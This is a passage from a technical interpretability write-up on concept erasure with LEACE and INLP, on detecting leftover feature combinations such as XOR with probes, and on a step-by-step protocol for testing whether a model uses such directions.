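| Cosine ρ | Share of squared length left | Minimum stretch if an edit preserves w exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.1 |

The middle column is for an orthogonal projection, and the last column applies the bound from *Hidden not Deleted*. The stretch doesn't improve a refitted probe's performance, because that depends only on the set of erased directions.

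Measuring w before the erasure can reveal such an overlap. Noise makes the estimated vector too long, even when w is zero. Estimating w separately on two halves of the data and taking the dot product of the estimates corrects for this. The errors in the halves are independent, so the product equals the true squared length of w on average. If the product is clearly positive and XOR becomes unreadable after erasure, overlap is a likely explanation.

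INLP can destroy a combination even without any overlap, because it deletes more directions than it needs to. Jiang ran INLP on the parity models with a limit of 100 directions out of 128, then let the models run on the edited activations. In the table, the losses are shares of the accuracy above chance:

| Architecture | Directions removed | Refitted probe afterwards | Task accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
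|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |

In the LSTM models, which use an older recurrent architecture, INLP removed more than three quarters of the dimensions, and a new probe still read parity with 86% accuracy. INLP can therefore fail in two ways at once, by leaving a constituent readable and by deleting the combination. Removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional space removes, on average, 78% of any given vector's squared length. INLP's directions are not random, so the loss for w could be larger or smaller.

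Wider models make this harder to avoid. Jiang let INLP remove up to 256 directions from pretrained models with 768-coordinate activations, and only 4 of 16 runs brought the probe to chance. As a control, an experimenter who uses INLP should remove the same number of random directions and check whether XOR survives. Even if it does, the particular directions INLP chose may still have overlapped with w. LEACE avoids most of this problem.

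### A protocol

The following order puts the checks that can invalidate the result before the result itself.

1. **Balance the cells.** Use equal numbers of inputs for each combination of A and B, within each topic and each phrasing. Base rates change how readable AND and XOR are after erasure, and balance makes XOR uncorrelated with both features.
2. **Split the data three ways.** Fit the eraser on one part, train the probes on another and test them on the third. Keep a statement, its negation and its versions with other names in the same part. With 600 independent test statements, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2 percentage points.
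3. **Erase A and B with LEACE.** If there are fewer examples than dimensions, first reduce the activations to a few hundred principal components, chosen on the eraser's data.
4. **Confirm that A and B are at chance.** Train new linear probes for both and report their log loss and AUROC on the test data. Use all test inputs together for this check. Within the inputs that share a value of B, a surviving combination makes A readable again, so a high score there doesn't mean that the erasure failed.
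5. **Probe for the combination.** The baseline for XOR is now 50%, not the 75% that a probe could get from OR before the erasure. For AND, compare the log loss with that of a constant guess.
6. **Repeat the test with random labels and with arbitrary pairs of features.** Random labels show how high a score can get by chance. He and colleagues set their detection limit for CelebA this way, at an AUROC of 0.523. Arbitrary pairs, such as a speaker's name and an unrelated word, show whether the pair of interest is special.
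7. **Erase the joint label.** This is the positive control, because joint-label erasure must remove every linear trace of AND and XOR. If the probe still succeeds, the eraser does not carry over to new data or the probe exploits something other than the cell means.
8. **Test on unseen wording.** Apply the same eraser and probe to new phrasings and topics, and check again that A and B are at chance there. If they are not, the eraser needs more varied training text before the result for the combination means anything.

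Anyone who tests several layers and picks the best also has to correct for that selection. If the combination is absent from all 40 layers tested and their errors are independent, the best layer will still score about 54% on 600 statements by chance.

| Result on new data | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A or B is above chance | None about AND. On balanced data, an XOR probe that beats a constant guess in log loss still implies an interaction. |
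| A, B and the combination are all at chance | Any interaction outside the erased directions is too weak for this test. There may be a stronger one inside them. |
| Only the combination is above chance, and joint-label erasure removes it | The activations contain an interaction vector that is not confined to the erased directions. |
| The same, but arbitrary pairs score just as high | The interaction exists, but nothing suggests that the model treats this pair specially. |
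| The combination is readable only in familiar wording | The probe may rely on a cue in the wording. |
| Only a nonlinear probe reads the combination | The activations may differ in spread between cells, or the probe may compute the combination from remnants of A and B. |

The third result is the strongest that probing can give, and it still leaves open whether the model computed AND, OR or XOR.

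### From decodable to used

To find out whether the model uses the combination, an experimenter has to intervene on the leftover direction. On balanced data, Cov(x, XOR) = −w/8, so LEACE with XOR as its only label removes only the direction of w. A and B stay linearly readable unless their directions coincide with it. After refitting probes to confirm that XOR is no longer linearly readable and that A and B still are, the experimenter can run the remaining layers and measure a behaviour that requires the combination.

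The edit has to change the same vector that the probe read. Jiang warns that common software returns a Mamba block's output in two parts, and that storing only one of them gives the activation from one block earlier. The effect of deleting the chosen direction should also be compared with the effect of deleting random directions that have about as much variance. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 closest in variance to the probe's direction. Deleting any of these had almost no effect on the models, so a large effect from deleting the chosen direction is meaningful.

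If performance stays the same after the combination is removed, the model did not need it at that layer, though another layer or token may still have supplied the information. In one of Jiang's parity models, INLP removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, and the model lost no accuracy. The layer where a probe is most accurate is also a poor guide to where an edit will matter. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but deleting its direction there lowered performance by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 46 for the same edit four layers earlier.

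The choice of behaviour matters too. When Punglia and colleagues weakened the language directions inside Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct maths answers rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, so the improvement came largely with a switch of language. A difference in output alone is even less informative. Razdan and Balamurugan compared a steering edit with a copy that lacked only its fitted matrix. The texts differed in 285 of 480 pairs, yet the matrix had no consistent effect on the traits it was meant to suppress.

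For the XOR of "Alice" and "not", nobody has identified a behaviour that should change, so a null result would be hard to interpret. A better choice is a task whose answer is the combination itself, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another when both the context and the replaced phrase matter. In such a task, the experimenter can also reverse the combination without changing A or B. In balanced data, this means subtracting w/2 from activations where A and B agree and adding w/2 where they differ. If the model's answers flip, later layers can use the direction. But Jiang cites earlier work in which such an edit changed the output through a normally dormant pathway, so the experimenter also needs to test deleting w. If the model normally relies on the combination, the deletion should make its answers worse.
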